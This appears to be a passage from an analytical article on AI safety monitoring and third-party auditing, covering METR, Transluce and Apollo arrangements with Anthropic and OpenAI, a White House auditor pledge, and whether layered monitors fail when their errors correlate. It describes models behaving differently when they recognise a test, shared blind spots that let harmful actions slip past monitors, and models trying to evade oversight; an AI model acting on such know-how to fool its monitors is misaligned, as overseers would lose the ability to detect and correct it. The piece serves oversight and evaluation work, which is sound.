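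The developer can also test a monitor on cases where the answer is already known, as researchers did when they bought fake Twitter accounts. The developer can repeat a test thousands of times, whereas a university can't ask a student to write the same essay again under different conditions. And because the developer can restrict a model's access to sensitive systems, a failure to flag something doesn't have to lead to serious harm.

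Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good results might not carry over to ordinary use. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and this problem was its main disagreement with the company. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

Copies of a model also have the same habits, so a monitor that misses something the model tends to do may miss it in every copy. A monitor that misses one student's rewriting may still catch other students, because they may use different tools. Partly for this reason, the August report gives different levels of confidence for different kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misbehaviour that it knows about or that occurs only in particular contexts,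 but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown misbehaviour throughout a model's work.

An AI company that runs the monitor on its own model may also gain from fewer flags, because it may be able to release the model sooner if the monitor finds nothing. In contrast, when Turnitin misses a humanized essay, it is the student who benefits from the better grade.

### Who checks the monitors?

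Outsiders usually cannot see what a company's monitor missed, so they rely on the company, or someone it gives access, to tell them. That makes an audit a credence good for the public, as bot detection is for advertisers.

For their October review of Anthropic's August report, METR's reviewers relied only on the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

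The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. But they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

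METR has since gained more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had begun working with "employee-like" access. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its criteria for evaluators' independence include holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. That is plausible, and some details of a monitor may also have to stay secret for it to work. METR was allowed to say that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers still cannot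 check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for its six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

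The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because some of the risk arises before release. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which began earlier in development. Under these terms, the board committee might learn about a serious failure in an internal model without the public finding out.

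*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms for the pilot programme. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

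On 3 December, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, covering controls that monitor whether models access other systems in unexpected ways. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

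| Arrangement | Who pays | What the company can keep from the public | Who can see failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Unpaid in an earlier evaluation | Confidential details, but it has no veto | Six METR staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unpaid, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Transluce's embedded staff and a board committee |
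| Auditors under the White House deadline | The companies hire them | Not specified in the commitments | Not specified in the commitments |

The "earlier evaluation" is METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, carried out under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs the company's permission to continue, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

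METR discloses the social ties itself, and it does not approve everything it receives. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one and that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence from other sources. The criticism is a good sign of independent judgement, but it does not answer Gyges's point about authority, because a company that disliked such criticism could give METR less access next time.

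If companies can choose among several auditors, lenient ones may get more work. So far this is conjecture, since no evidence has emerged of an AI company choosing an auditor for leniency. The risk is greater because, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An AI auditor who runs too few tests may only have made a questionable judgement, whereas a financial auditor who ignores a missing invoice has broken a known rule.

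### What would each side expect to see?

People who think monitoring fails under pressure expect its results to make models look better behaved than they are. They predict that as companies use a monitor to train and select models, flags will become rarer while outside investigators keep finding incidents it missed. A monitor kept out of training would find more problems than one whose results were used to train the model. Models' readable reasoning would become a less reliable guide to what they do, and companies would loosen blocking rules when customers complained about interruptions.

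Defenders of layered monitoring reply that it does not have to catch everything. If three monitors each miss 20 percent of harmful actions and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.8 percent (0.2³). Keeping some of the monitors secret makes it harder to adjust to all three, and a harmful plan with several steps gives them several chances to detect it. On this view, the catch rate for new test cases should stay high from one generation of models to the next, even when the testers know about most of the monitors, and outsiders with full access should rarely find serious incidents that the company missed.

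The weakest assumption in that calculation is that the monitors' errors are independent. If 10 percent of harmful actions fall into a blind spot that all three monitors share, together they miss slightly more than 10 percent, even if their other errors are independent. Monitors built on the same AI model, or on the model they are watching, may well share blind spots. Human reviewers, access restrictions and monitors from different developers would probably add more protection than another copy of the same monitor.

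Both sides can cite the incidents at Anthropic. The company's first search missed an incident, which it found only because it was preparing material for outsiders. A much larger search with two layers then found nothing else as serious. The low level of harm so far is weak evidence for either side, because METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and a monitor has not had a hard test until a capable model has tried to evade it.

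METR and OpenAI have completed one stress test of OpenAI's monitors and provisionally agreed on another, according to Mowshowitz. Repeating such a test on successive models, at the same false-positive rate and with some cases never used in training, would help show which prediction is right. The results would be most useful if OpenAI published the rates of both misses and catches, which it could do without giving details that would help someone avoid the monitors.
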